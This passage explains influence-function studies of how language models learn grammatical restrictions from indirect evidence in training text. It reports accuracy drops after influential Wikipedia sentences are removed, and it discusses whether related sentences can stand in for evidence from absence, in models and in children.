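Here $N$ is the number of training sentences, $g_i$ measures how the error on sentence $i$ changes as the model's numbers change, and $q$ measures the same for the error on the test pairs. $H$ adjusts for how sensitive the overall training error is to each change. If $g_i$ and $q$ point in similar directions, a training step that improves the model on sentence $i$ also improves it on the test pairs. The same kind of overlap makes "told me" raise the probability of "explained me". Dai and colleagues also scaled the scores so that sentences with large effects on everything didn't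 dominate.

From about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, they took the 60,000 highest-scoring ones that weren't direct examples of the pattern and trained new models without them. Compared with removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, this lowered accuracy on new test pairs for all 15 patterns, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that mattered for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points relative to the original models, so the method hadn't just found generally useful sentences.

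Shared structure explains the effect better than shared vocabulary, because removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar words hurt performance less. One test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves / \*itself", and an influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Both have a long plural subject followed by "themselves", but the training sentence has no relative clause, so it didn't count as a direct example.

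Some of these sentences are less indirect than the name suggests. For the choice between "this sketch" and "\*this sketches", one influential sentence contained "those products". It directly shows that "those" goes with a plural, and it counted as indirect only because "products" wasn't on the test's list of nouns.

The largest effects are also harder to interpret than the median. For pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized / \*criticized Karen", accuracy was 51% after random removal and 6% after removal of the influential sentences. A model that had merely lost its evidence should score about 50%. A score of 6% means that the remaining text or the wording of the test pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer, and that the removed sentences had been counteracting this.

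One of the 15 patterns concerns verbs that can't be used in a certain construction, as in "\*Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina". For this pattern, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 5.8 points more than removing random sentences did, and the models still chose correctly 81% of the time. The evidence for this restriction seems to be spread over many sentences, or to include direct examples that remained in the text.

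### Absence or related sentences?

These studies suggest that a model may reject "are smiled by" because it has learned from many other sentences that "smile" behaves like "sleep", and has learned how verbs of that kind are used, rather than because it never saw the phrase. Much of the learning that researchers attribute to absence could be learning from related sentences, in children as well as in models.

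It is unclear how much indirect negative evidence contributes, because Dai and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores for a good and a bad sentence, which changes if either score does. Guo and colleagues' score has the same limitation. Prediction also mixes positive and indirect negative evidence, since a sentence in which several personalities "portray themselves" counts both for "themselves" after a plural subject and against "itself".

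Evidence from related sentences can't always replace evidence from absence. It helps when a word's behaviour follows from its resemblance to other words, but for an arbitrary exception the learner has only the uses of that word to go on. The learner also has to find the right resemblances. Oba and colleagues' models often didn't find them, and Bonial and colleagues' models didn't extend the restriction on "asleep" to "asneld". A child who generalises from "a few days" to "a beautiful five days", and not to "a five beautiful days", has some bias about which similarities matter. Misra and Mahowald found that models with a transformer's general design could learn a usable bias from text. They note that their results are also compatible with theories in which rare structures derive from common ones, so the models' success doesn't establish what form that knowledge takes in people.
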